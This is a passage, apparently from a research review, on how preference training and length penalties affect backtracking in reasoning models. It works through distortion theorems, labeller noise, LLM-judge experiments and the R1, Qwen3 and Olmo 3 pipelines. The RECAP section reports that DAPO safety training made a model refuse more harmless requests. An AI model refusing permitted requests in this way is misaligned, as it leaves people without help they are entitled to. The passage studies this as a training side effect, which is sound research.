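2. Let the questions in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, those in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on, with the other strategies in a fixed order. The training method sees these rankings and produces a model.
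3. Take one representation with 1,000 questions, 100 from each group. The model divides its probability among the strategies, so at least one of the ten favourites gets no more than 10%. Suppose this is strategy 7.
4. Now set the utilities. On the 100 questions in group 7, strategy 7 is worth 1 and the others almost nothing. On the other 900 questions, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

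The trained model earns at most about 100 × 0.1 + 900 × 0.01 = 19. A model that always used strategy 7 would earn about 100 + 9 = 109, or 5.7 times as much. The training method could not detect this from the rankings, because they would have been the same if group 3 had been the important one. As the number of strategies grows, the ratio in this construction approaches √|S|/2.

The theorem describes a worst case, in which the utilities are chosen after the training method is fixed. It guarantees that every method does badly on some goal, but developers' real goals may be nothing like that one. It also reveals little about a choice between only two strategies, because the bound is then an unspecified constant times √2, which might be less than 1. The argument that preference training suppresses backtracking therefore depends more on the three-question example and on whether backtracking is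 a compromise candidate.

### When inconsistent labels reveal strength

Real labellers are not perfectly consistent, and their mistakes may provide the missing information about how much better one option is than another. Somebody choosing between options with utilities of 0.8 and 0 should make fewer mistakes than somebody choosing between 1 and 0.9. If labellers choose more reliably when the difference is large, developers can estimate its size from how often labellers agree.

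A more general form of the Bradley–Terry model shows how well this works:

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(u(a)-u(b))}}$$

Here u is utility, and a larger β means a more reliable labeller. The table applies this formula to the direct and backtracking strategies from the example.

| β | Chooses direct on questions 1 and 2 | Chooses backtracking on question 3 | Backtracking's share of all comparisons |
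|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 69.0% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 98.2% | 57.9% |
| 20 | 88.1% | nearly 100% | 41.3% |
| No mistakes | 100% | 100% | 33.3% |

More careful labelling can lead to a worse model. Backtracking wins when labellers are unreliable, but as they become more reliable it starts to lose at a β of about 11, when they choose the direct answer 75% of the time on the first two questions.

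Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove a general result of this kind for users who disagree. If labellers follow the formula above, the distortion of RLHF has an upper limit that depends on β but not on the number of options. This limit lies between β and a multiple of β². If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion much below β/2. These results leave out the KL penalty. With a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of sampling pairs it has no upper limit.

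Zhao and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on noise. Nobody can easily verify that inconsistency tracks the strength of a preference, and they think it unlikely to do so for reasoning. Developers would also need to know the exact relationship in advance. And under some plausible relationships, the labels still hide what matters. Suppose labellers choose a over b with probability

$$\frac{u(a)}{u(a)+u(b)}$$

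They would then choose an answer worth 0.9 over one worth 0.3 75% of the time, and would choose 0.09 over 0.03 just as often. The labels show the ratio between two answers' values but not how important the question is. For this rule, the researchers prove that distortion can reach a constant times |S|. This bound is larger than √|S| because the theorem lets some questions matter more than others overall, not because noise makes preferences less useful.

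Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a more everyday example. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. The labels for both comparisons would be equally consistent, although the second difference matters far more. Preference datasets also tend to contain only one comparison per pair of answers, so developers can't measure how often labellers would agree.

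Zhao and colleagues offer no data on how consistently labellers judge reasoning. It seems plausible that people would agree more often on rejecting a wrong answer than on rejecting a needless "Wait", which would help backtracking. But if labellers reject both almost 100% of the time, the labels no longer show which problem is worse.

### What a few scores add

If labellers scored the answers in the example, adding up the scores would favour backtracking. They might not have to score every answer. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) studies elections in which each voter ranks all m candidates and scores a few of them. About (log m)² scores per voter are enough to keep the distortion below a constant, however many candidates there are.

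Their method first obtains the score of a voter's favourite. It then searches the ranking for the last candidate with at least half that score, the last with at least a quarter, and so on. Candidates between two of these points count as equal to the lower one. Each search repeatedly halves the part of the ranking that remains, so with 1,024 candidates it needs about ten scores. Ten searches cover every candidate with at least a thousandth of the favourite's score, using about 100 scores in total instead of 1,024. The scores can be inaccurate, as long as they are never off by more than a fixed factor.

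Zhao and colleagues cite this result as a promising way around their theorem. But the number of scores is small only relative to the number of strategies. Questions are the voters in their analogy, so a developer would need some scores for every question, as well as a complete ranking. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), one score per voter is too few, because distortion can still grow in proportion to the number of candidates. With only two or three strategies, scoring them all would be just as easy.

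Labellers could also call two answers a tie unless one is clearly better. If a difference of 0.1 counts as a tie in the example, the direct and backtracking strategies share the points for the first two places on questions 1 and 2. Backtracking then finishes with 4 points, the direct strategy with 3 and the third strategy with 2. Zhao and colleagues expect this to work only where a coarse measure of success is enough.

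A program that checks answers uses this kind of coarse measure. If the backtracking answers are all correct, both strategies pass on questions 1 and 2, but only backtracking passes on question 3.

Finer scores help only if the training method preserves their scale, and GRPO doesn't, because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the rollouts for each question backtrack. On questions 1 and 2, direct rollouts get a reward of 1 and backtracking rollouts get 0.9, so their advantages are +1 and −1. On question 3, direct rollouts get 0 and backtracking rollouts get 0.8, so their advantages are −1 and +1. Over the three questions, the direct strategy has the higher total advantage, just as it would win a majority vote. Without the division, the direct rollouts' advantages would be 0.05, 0.05 and −0.4, and backtracking would have the higher total.

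*GOPO* (2026), by contrast, deliberately removes the scale of the rewards and trains on the ranking of the answers. It argues that the size of a reward model's scores means little because reward models learn from comparisons. Using ranks may well be safer than trusting arbitrary numbers, and a model can improve by learning from them. But the model can't learn from ranks that question 3 matters more than the others.

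Comparisons do contain some evidence in favour of robust strategies. In the example, the direct strategy comes last on question 3, while backtracking never comes last. Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of possible scores for each answer, then judged answers by the low end of that range. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, one such model preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Judging answers this way might also protect backtracking, but it would be risky, because the rankings would look the same if question 3 hardly mattered.

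### Is backtracking a compromise candidate?

Zhao and colleagues ran three small experiments to connect the theory with real models. The first tested whether reasoning models are more robust to damage in their own chain of thought. While two models were writing, the researchers inserted "not" or "\*MEOW\*" every 100 tokens, or deleted five characters. They used 25 questions, five each from AIME 2024, MATH and three kinds of logic puzzle from the general benchmark LiveBench.

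| Change every 100 tokens | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7B Qwen distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 56% |
| Insert "not" | 28% | 56% |
| Insert "\*MEOW\*" | 28% | 44% |
| Delete five characters | 24% | 48% |

The reasoning model was unaffected by "not" and lost less accuracy than the ordinary model when characters were missing. With "\*MEOW\*", both models lost 12 points. The researchers report this as a fall of 30% for the ordinary model and 21% for the reasoning model, but the percentages differ only because the reasoning model started from a higher score.

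All eight results are multiples of 4%, which is equivalent to one question out of 25. On that scale, the ordinary model lost three, three and four questions, and the reasoning model lost none, three and two. If each question counted once, the standard errors would be about 10 points rather than the 4 the paper reports.

The models also differ in ways other than their training on reasoning traces. Zhao and colleagues describe the reasoning model as a distilled version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but DeepSeek made it from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. According to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), that model had extra pretraining on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical text. This extra pretraining may explain some of the reasoning model's advantage, especially on the ten mathematics questions.

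A model also doesn't need to backtrack after a stray "not", since it can ignore the word. The larger tests by von Recum and colleagues, described earlier, are better evidence that reasoning models recover from errors.

The finding that most of R1's backtracking is unnecessary comes from the second experiment. Gemini 2.0 Pro identified the backtracks in R1's answers to ten questions and judged whether each one was needed, and the researchers spot-checked the results. They sorted unnecessary backtracks into attempts to fix something that was already right, doubts about a correct step, and changes of strategy for no clear reason. In an example from the paper, R1 correctly calculated a triangle's area as 15√3 and then recalculated it with a different formula.

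The prompt may have encouraged Gemini to find unnecessary backtracks, because it said the aim was to count them and called the model under study "still rather dumb". But the conclusion is believable because it agrees with Kang and colleagues' much larger study.

It is less clear that R1's frequent backtracking comes from an inability to tell when it is needed. The classification used hindsight, so a sensible check counted as unnecessary if it found no error. Rewards for correct answers also don't remove harmless checks, as the previous section explained, so a model might keep making them even if it could recognise that they were unnecessary.

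### Which of two correct answers a judge prefers

The third experiment tested the central claim that labellers prefer direct answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 50 questions from MATH and 50 from LiveBench ten times each, at a high sampling temperature to vary the answers. Where possible, the researchers chose two correct answers to the same question, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro then acted as the labeller.

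The judge received either standard instructions, modelled on those OpenAI wrote for early RLHF, or short instructions to choose the better solution. In the main test, it compared the shortest direct answer with the longest backtracking one. To reduce the effect of length, the researchers repeated the test with the shortest answer of each kind. They also tried another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The table gives the share of choices for the direct answer, then the share for the backtracking answer.

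| Test | Instructions | MATH | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest backtracking answer | standard | 78% to 22% | 52% to 41% |
| | short | 94% to 6% | 70% to 30% |
| Shortest backtracking answer | standard | 72% to 28% | 56% to 44% |
| | short | 78% to 22% | 70% to 30% |
| Flash Thinking as judge | standard | 72% to 28% | 74% to 19% |
| | short | 78% to 22% | 78% to 19% |

The judge favoured the direct answer in every row. The standard instructions discourage "overly long or rambling answers", but they can't fully explain the preference, since it was even stronger for both judges with the short instructions. Length doesn't fully explain it either, although the shortest answer with backtracking may still have been longer than the shortest one without it.

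The evidence is weaker on LiveBench than on MATH. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs, but 27 is the only number up to 50 that fits the LiveBench percentages. The 52% to 41% result would then be 14 choices to 11, with two undecided, which could easily be chance. Several numbers fit the MATH result of 72% to 28%. It would be strong evidence with 50 pairs, but with 18 it would be 13 choices to 5, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

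The judge's preferences may also reflect something other than backtracking. Gemini 2.0 Flash had no special training in reasoning, and the paper's sample of its backtracking is muddled. In a puzzle about three people, the model writes that it has found a contradiction, keeps its arrangement anyway and then writes that everything fits. A careful reader could reject such an answer for its poor logic. People might also choose differently from the judge, which was a language model from the same family as the writer. The judge was given the whole reasoning, whereas some developers give a reward model only the final answer.

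### Pairs with only one correct answer

Every pair in the judge test contained two correct answers. This separates the judge's taste from correctness, but it leaves out the cases where backtracking is most useful. In real preference data, some pairs have a correct answer with backtracking and a wrong answer without it, and most labellers would probably choose the correct one.

A rough calculation shows how many such pairs backtracking would need. Let w be the share of comparisons that it wins when both answers are correct, and f the share of pairs in which only the backtracking answer is correct. Assume that labellers always recognise the correct answer and that the direct answer is never the only correct one. Backtracking then wins more than half of all comparisons if

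$$f+(1-f)\,w>0.5$$

For the length-controlled tests with standard instructions, f has to exceed 11% on LiveBench and 31% on MATH. For the most lopsided result, 94% to 6%, it has to exceed 47%.

The benefit of backtracking is often smaller than that. In Kang and colleagues' study, what models wrote after their first candidate answer added at most 3.5 points to their average accuracy. This excludes backtracking before the first answer, which may be more valuable. If the overall benefit is similarly small, a mild dislike of backtracking would make responses that backtrack lose most comparisons.

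Whether this result would be a mistake depends on how much readers mind the extra text. If backtracking turns 3.5% of answers from wrong to right, it is worth having as long as the extra text on each of the other questions bothers readers by less than about 3.6% of the value of a correct answer. Someone who reads only the conclusion would probably mind it less than that, but someone who has to read several pages of backtracking might mind it more, and the preference data would then be right for that person.

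### Paying for a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum reach a similar impossibility result with a simpler argument. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another cares more about the second. The developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, so they produce identical preference data. Any training method that uses only this data must give both developers the same model, which will be the wrong one for one of them.

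Unlike Zhao and colleagues' theorem, this proof does not quantify the loss, but it makes very few assumptions. It applies whenever no available model is best on every prompt. Such conflicts between prompts occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

Their solution is to ask labellers how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. A payment of $5 should mean five times as much as a payment of $1, whatever the prompt. Their training method, CDPO, is a version of DPO that uses these amounts. For a worse answer y, a better answer y′ and a payment w, it minimises

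$$\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-w\right)^2$$

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the frozen copy and λ is a constant. Ordinary DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, regardless of how much better it is. CDPO raises it further when labellers would pay more for it.

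Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on chatbot conversations. Giving them took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing an answer. The payments were hypothetical, and labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a separate set of examples that several people labelled.

One experiment closely resembles the three-question example. Labellers judged the answers of two models that differed on three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. DPO gave more weight to the model they preferred, or to either model if they liked both equally, in 83.3% of 401 cases, and CDPO did so in 90.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. A lack of scores therefore does sometimes lead to choosing the wrong model, but comparisons alone were enough in most cases.

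In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied both the comparisons and the exact differences in score. CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. Human scores would be noisier than the reward model's.

With the real payments, the two methods chose the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6% of the time for CDPO and 51.1% for DPO. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the payment, CDPO scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. CDPO also did slightly better where the answers differed in substance, while DPO did better where they differed in style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. None of these tests involved long reasoning traces, but this kind of shift from style to substance would help backtracking, which can make an answer correct even though it usually makes it less tidy.

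## What preference training does to reasoning in practice

The impossibility results above leave open whether preference training helps or harms reasoning. The effect depends on which answers developers pair and how much of each answer they score. This is easy to see in DPO, because its update is simple enough to follow token by token.

### How DPO treats a correction

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, train a model to minimise this loss for each pair:

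$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big),\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here y_w is the preferred answer to question x and y_l is the rejected one. As in CDPO, π is the model in training and π_ref is its frozen copy, so h(y) shows how much more probable training has made an answer. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. Each training step moves the weights in the direction

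$$\beta\,s\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The factor s is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the model learns to rank it correctly. At the start of training, the model and the copy are identical, so s is ½ for every pair. A pair whose rejected answer is badly wrong therefore gets the same weight at first as a pair whose rejected answer only contains a needless "Wait".

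The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. DPO therefore lowers the probability of every token in the rejected answer, given the tokens before it. In the Countdown pair from the first section, the preferred answer goes straight to the solution, while the rejected one writes 25 × 2 = 50, then "Wait", then the correct solution. Training makes the model less likely to write 25 × 2, which is useful. It also makes "Wait" less likely after 25 × 2 = 50, and the correction less likely after "Wait". Training on the preferred answer can't directly offset these last two effects, because that answer never reaches 25 × 2 = 50.

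The trained model may then make fewer mistakes but recover from a smaller share of them. If a model makes a mistake in 20% of attempts and recovers from half of those mistakes, it ends up wrong 10% of the time. If training reduces its mistakes to 15% of attempts but it recovers from only 30% of them, it ends up wrong 10.5% of the time.

The result depends on the other answer in the pair. Suppose that after 25 × 2 = 50 the model writes "Wait" 40% of the time and otherwise carries on. If one logit controls this choice, as in the GRPO example, training pushes that logit by the following amounts, leaving out the common factor βs.

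| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Push on "Wait" after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, right | Mistake, "Wait", correction, right | −0.6 |
| No mistake, right | Mistake, "Wait", failed correction, wrong | −0.6 |
| No mistake, right | Mistake, no "Wait", wrong | +0.4 |
| Mistake, "Wait", correction, right | Same mistake, no "Wait", wrong | +1.0 |

A wrong rejected answer therefore helps teach backtracking only if it didn't backtrack. If it backtracked and was still wrong, DPO discourages "Wait" just as it does when the correction worked. The last pair is the best for teaching recovery. Both answers begin with the same mistake, 25 × 2, so DPO's updates on those tokens cancel exactly, and the model learns to write "Wait" without learning to make the mistake.

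### Better answers, fewer admitted errors

Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, used DPO to train one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve problems and another to check answers. They sampled up to five solutions to each of 2,000 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset, looking for a right and a wrong solution to each. In the *forward* pairs, the preferred text is the right solution. In the *backward* pairs, both texts are checks of a proposed answer, and the preferred one gives the correct verdict, PASS or FAIL. They did not report a model trained on both kinds of pair.

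At test time, each model solved a problem and then checked its own answer in a separate step. The researchers tested the original and forward models on 350 problems and the backward model on 250. The counts below are calculated from those totals and the reported percentages.

| | Original | Forward DPO | Backward DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Wrong answers marked FAIL | 40 of 59 (67.8%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 19 of 41 (46.3%) |
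| Right answers marked FAIL | 39 of 291 (13.4%) | 31 of 303 (10.2%) | 9 of 209 (4.3%) |

Forward training made the model somewhat more accurate but much less likely to admit an error. The 3.5-point gain in accuracy could be chance, because with 350 problems the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points. The fall in admitted errors is better established, at 23 points with a standard error of about 9.

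Only a small part of the fall could come from forward training removing the obvious errors and leaving those that are hard to spot. Even if the original model had caught all twelve of the errors that disappeared, it would still have caught 28 of the other 47, or 60%.

After backward training, the model accepted more of its wrong answers, but it also stopped rejecting most of the right ones it used to reject. When it wrote "FAIL", the answer was wrong in 19 of 28 cases, compared with 40 of 79 for the original model and 21 of 52 for the forward-trained one. If most of the answers in its training pairs were right, "PASS" would usually have been the preferred verdict, which could have taught the model to reject fewer answers. Process-level training in S2R similarly made the model's verdicts more accurate, but the model caught slightly fewer errors.

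Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference training makes models more confident in whatever they write. Their test shows that accuracy can hold steady or rise while a model gets worse at recognising its own mistakes. It doesn't show whether the models also backtrack less while solving a problem, because they check their work in response to a separate prompt.

### When the reward model reads only the answer

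In both experiments, the preference in each pair applies to the reasoning itself. Developers can instead hide the reasoning from whatever scores the answers, and this probably affects backtracking more than any other choice. Training still changes the probability of the tokens in the reasoning, because the model generated them. But the scorer can't penalise a "Wait" it doesn't see, so backtracking becomes more or less common depending on the answers it leads to, much as in RLVR.

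The hybrid of RLHF and RLVR that Bhaskar and colleagues built works this way. They call it *reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking* (RLMT), and in the notation of the first section it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\ (z,y)\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The reward r comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, so the method also works for requests that have no reference answer to check against, such as meal plans and essay outlines.

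The researchers made 40 training runs with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, starting from both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. They used PPO, GRPO and a form of DPO that trains on freshly sampled answers. Most runs began with a warm-up on 6,000 prompts with answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's real reasoning is hidden, so the researchers had it write a simulated trace before each answer. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 7,500 requests from real conversations. For each reasoning model, they trained a matching model that answered directly.

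The table shows average scores on three chat benchmarks for the GRPO runs. In each cell, the first figure is for direct answers and the second is for answers after reasoning.

| Starting model | After warm-up | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 11.5 | 32.1 / 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 / 18.8 | 31.0 / 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 / 19.4 | 35.8 / 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 / 21.1 | 31.8 / 39.2 |

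Bhaskar and colleagues put the benefit of reasoning at 3–7 points on these benchmarks. For the two base models, the benefit was already there after the warm-up, and reinforcement learning did not increase it. For the two instruction-tuned models, reinforcement learning raised it from 0.9 to 8.2 points in one and from 4.0 to 7.4 in the other. Base models trained without the warm-up also gained more than 5 points from reasoning, so imitating Gemini can't fully explain the benefit.

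Reasoning did not help on every test. It lowered the Qwen base model's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, from 72.8 to 67.3 and made little difference on MATH-500. A reward model that reads only the answer can still reward the wrong things in it. With a weaker reward model, reasoning still improved chat scores by 6 points but lowered creative writing scores by 8.

Training also changed how the model planned. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare traces from the best Llama model before and after reinforcement learning, on 1,024 chat requests. Before reinforcement learning, the model tended to outline sections and subsections and work through them in order. Afterwards, it more often listed the constraints first, grouped its ideas, and went back to revise earlier parts of the plan. In a separate run that started from a base model, both the reasoning and the answers grew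 longer as training went on.

Going back to revise a plan counts as backtracking here, so preference data can strengthen backtracking in at least some conditions. However, the comparison relies on a language model's judgment of general traits and does not count backtracks. The researchers also did not train a matching model whose reward model was given the trace as well, so the comparison does not show how much hiding the trace from the reward model matters.

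### Rewarding recovery from a bad start

Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if a model never practises recovering from bad reasoning. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, deal with this by starting some rollouts in the middle of a mistake. Their method, RECAP, trains models to refuse harmful requests and to help with harmless ones:

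1. For half of the safety prompts, they place up to 500 words of bad reasoning at the start of the model's own chain of thought. For a harmful request, this text comes from a model that tends to comply. For a harmless one, it comes from a model that refuses too much.
2. The model continues the reasoning and answers, 16 times per prompt.
3. The reward depends only on the final answer.
4. Training then proceeds as in DAPO, but leaves the inserted words out of the update.

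For example, the model might receive a question about stopping a Python program, along with inserted reasoning that the request is unsafe and it should refuse. It earns a high reward only if it changes course and helps. All 16 rollouts share the same mistake and differ in whether they recover, as in the last row of the DPO table above. Leaving out the inserted words lets the update reinforce the recovery without reinforcing the mistake, as the cancellation does in DPO.

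The researchers used 5,000 prompts to train two models distilled from R1. Of these prompts, 3,000 were ordinary mathematics problems with nothing inserted. They compared RECAP with DAPO on the same prompts. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Before training | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
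| The same, with unsafe reasoning inserted | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers to disguised harmful requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests that sound harmful | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
| MATH-500 | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

DAPO made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests, a side effect that RECAP avoided. The disguised requests came with no inserted reasoning, so RECAP's training helped in normal use too. On these requests, the RECAP model reflected on its reasoning in 74.2% of responses, compared with 43.9% after DAPO. Total response length stayed about the same.

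The inserted reasoning has to be wrong. When Peng and colleagues inserted safe reasoning before harmful requests, the model did worse than with no insertion, apparently because it could earn the reward by following the inserted reasoning. Inserting bad reasoning into some safety prompts worked better than inserting it into all of them, which gave the model no practice at starting its reasoning well.

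One result casts doubt on how much the written reflection contributes. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the entire chain of thought with unsafe reasoning, so the model had to answer immediately. The RECAP model still gave safe answers 98.1% of the time, almost as often as when it could continue reasoning. It had evidently learned to answer safely regardless of its reasoning, as well as to reflect more. This is enough for harmful requests, because a refusal doesn't depend on earlier steps. In mathematics, the answer usually depends on them, so the model has to find and replace the faulty step to recover. Peng and colleagues leave extending the method to mathematics for future work, noting that it is unclear which flawed mathematical traces would make good training material.

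### Three published pipelines

The reports on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 Think give accuracy at different stages of training. All three pipelines use preferences, but in different ways.

In R1's last training stage, the helpfulness reward model scored only the final summary, while the harmlessness reward model also scored the reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers, which DeepSeek-V3 had judged four times each. None of the pairs involved reasoning questions, and the developers kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset. A simple preference for short answers would therefore have been hard to learn from the data, and the model's input contained no backtracking in any case.

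R1's training also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language. The reward was the share of words in the reasoning that were in the target language, so it was a rule rather than a learned preference. The developers found that it slightly reduced performance, but they kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

The preference pairs in Olmo 3 Think's DPO stage contain complete reasoning traces. *Olmo 3* explains that, for each prompt, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. Both models had reasoning switched on, and no labeller judged the pairs. The developers call this method *delta learning* because the model learns from the difference in quality between the two answers.

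The difference between the preferred and rejected answers matters more than the quality of the preferred ones. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter development model, SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised it to 72.9.

The table shows scores before and after each of these stages. R1's MATH scores are for the 500-problem subset. AlpacaEval 2 is a chat benchmark in which a language model chooses the better of two answers.

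| Stage | AIME 2024 | MATH | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, last stage | 78.1 → 79.8 | 95.4 → 97.3 | 64.6 → 65.9 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, DPO | 69.6 → 74.6 | 94.4 → 92.4 | 67.8 → 75.1 | 43.9 → 50.6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, DPO | 73.5 → 76.0 | 95.6 → 95.9 | 75.8 → 81.9 | 69.1 → 78.6 |

R1 improved greatly in chat with no loss in mathematics or programming. Rule-based rewards for correct answers ran throughout the stage and could have made up for any damage from the preference rewards, so this result doesn't show that the preference rewards were harmless by themselves.

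The Olmo results are more informative because that stage used only DPO. If DPO had suppressed a robust strategy, accuracy should have fallen most on hard problems. Instead, the smaller model lost 2 points on MATH, where most problems are easy for it, and gained 5 on AIME. Its chance of solving an AIME problem at least once in up to 32 attempts also rose, even though its token choices became less varied.

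This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, because the Olmo labels depend on which model wrote an answer, not on which answer is better. In the three-question example, backtracking lost two comparisons because it was slightly worse on those questions. If a stronger model had written all the backtracking answers and a weaker one all the direct answers, Olmo-style labels would favour backtracking on all three. The method therefore reinforces the stronger model's habits together, whether or not each one helps, and it needs a stronger model to imitate.

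The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) shows that Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on, became less accurate on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench over the last two of its four post-training stages, ending at 81.4% and 65.7%. The first two stages were SFT on long reasoning traces and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The third used SFT to add a mode without reasoning, and the fourth was general reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, some of them scored by a reward model trained on human preferences. Qwen3's developers suspect that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's ability to solve hard problems.

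Preference training can't be the only cause of the decline, because the decline began in the third stage, which uses only SFT. The fourth stage also combines preference rewards with rule-based rewards and scores against reference answers. The family's largest model did not decline on AIME 2024, scoring 85.1% after the second stage and 85.7% at release.

### Accuracy is not a count of backtracking

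All of these stage-by-stage results are benchmark scores. A model can lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to backtracking, such as forgotten knowledge. If it makes fewer mistakes, it can also stop backtracking without losing accuracy. To test whether preference training suppresses backtracking, researchers would have to count backtracks in the same model, on the same problems, before and after the preference stage. Several reports from 2026 come close to this.

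The Olmo 3 family shows why self-correction should be counted separately after each training stage. *Olmo 3* also describes an Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, self-correction appears in 34.5% of the Think model's traces after SFT but in only 1.0% of the Instruct model's, on 1,443 questions. Both models were measured before DPO, so preference training did not cause this difference, but a comparison of only the finished models could not have shown that. The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT weights, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* explains that it then trained on about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces. This second round of SFT is the most likely reason for the difference.

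DPO then made the Instruct model much more accurate. At 7 billion parameters, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 6.7% to 23.5%, and reinforcement learning brought it to 44.3%. These scores alone can't show whether the self-correction came back.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) examined the reasoning of the same 7-billion-parameter Instruct model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR. The task was adding long numbers, where the digits carried from one column to the next are known exactly. Dalton gave the reasoning written at each stage to the models from the other stages and measured how often they reached the right sum. Reasoning written after RLVR helped more than reasoning written after SFT or DPO, whichever model received it.

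After both DPO and RLVR, the model's answers were sensitive to the carries written in its reasoning, but only RLVR brought a comparable gain in accuracy. So in this model, preference training seems to have made the answer depend on the written steps without making those steps much more useful. Addition rarely requires a change of approach, so the experiment provides little evidence about backtracking.

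*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) counts backtracks, but it compares reinforcement learning with SFT and includes no preference stage. The researchers sampled 100 attempts at each of 80 physics problems. The original model backtracked about 24 times per attempt, and reinforcement learning left this average almost unchanged. But the average rose from 12.9 to 20.6 in correct attempts and fell in incorrect ones. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning moved backtracking towards problems the model could solve.

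A simpler possibility is that the trained model solves more of the hard problems. Its correct attempts would then include more long traces with many backtracks, even if it backtracks as often as before on each problem. Comparing backtrack counts problem by problem would distinguish the two explanations.

SFT reduced the average to 14.4 backtracks per trace, with declines in both correct and incorrect attempts. But traces grew from 7,148 tokens in the original model to 8,361, so trace length, like accuracy, is a poor substitute for counting backtracks.

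## How length penalties and later training can remove backtracking

Long traces are slow and expensive to generate, so developers often train reasoning models to write less. Some penalize length in the reinforcement learning reward, and others train on preference pairs that favor the shorter of two correct answers. This training can remove backtracking. A model can also lose backtracking by accident when developers later fine-tune it on answers without long reasoning.

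### When backtracking is worth its tokens

Take a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty of c for every 1,000 tokens. If backtracking adds T thousand tokens to a response, it raises the average reward when

$$a_{\text{back}}-a_{\text{direct}}>c\,T$$

where a_back and a_direct are the model's accuracy with and without backtracking. With a penalty of 0.1 and 2,000 extra tokens, backtracking costs 0.2, so it has to raise accuracy by more than 20 points.

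| Questions | Accuracy without backtracking | Accuracy with backtracking | Gain | Cost | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.10 |
| Easy | 97% | 98% | 0.01 | 0.20 | −0.19 |

If the model can tell hard questions from easy ones, training will preserve backtracking on the hard ones and remove it from the easy ones. Any length penalty between 0.005 and 0.15 per 1,000 tokens would have this effect here.

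If the model can't distinguish them, it has to treat both kinds alike. Let h be the share of hard questions. Backtracking then survives only if

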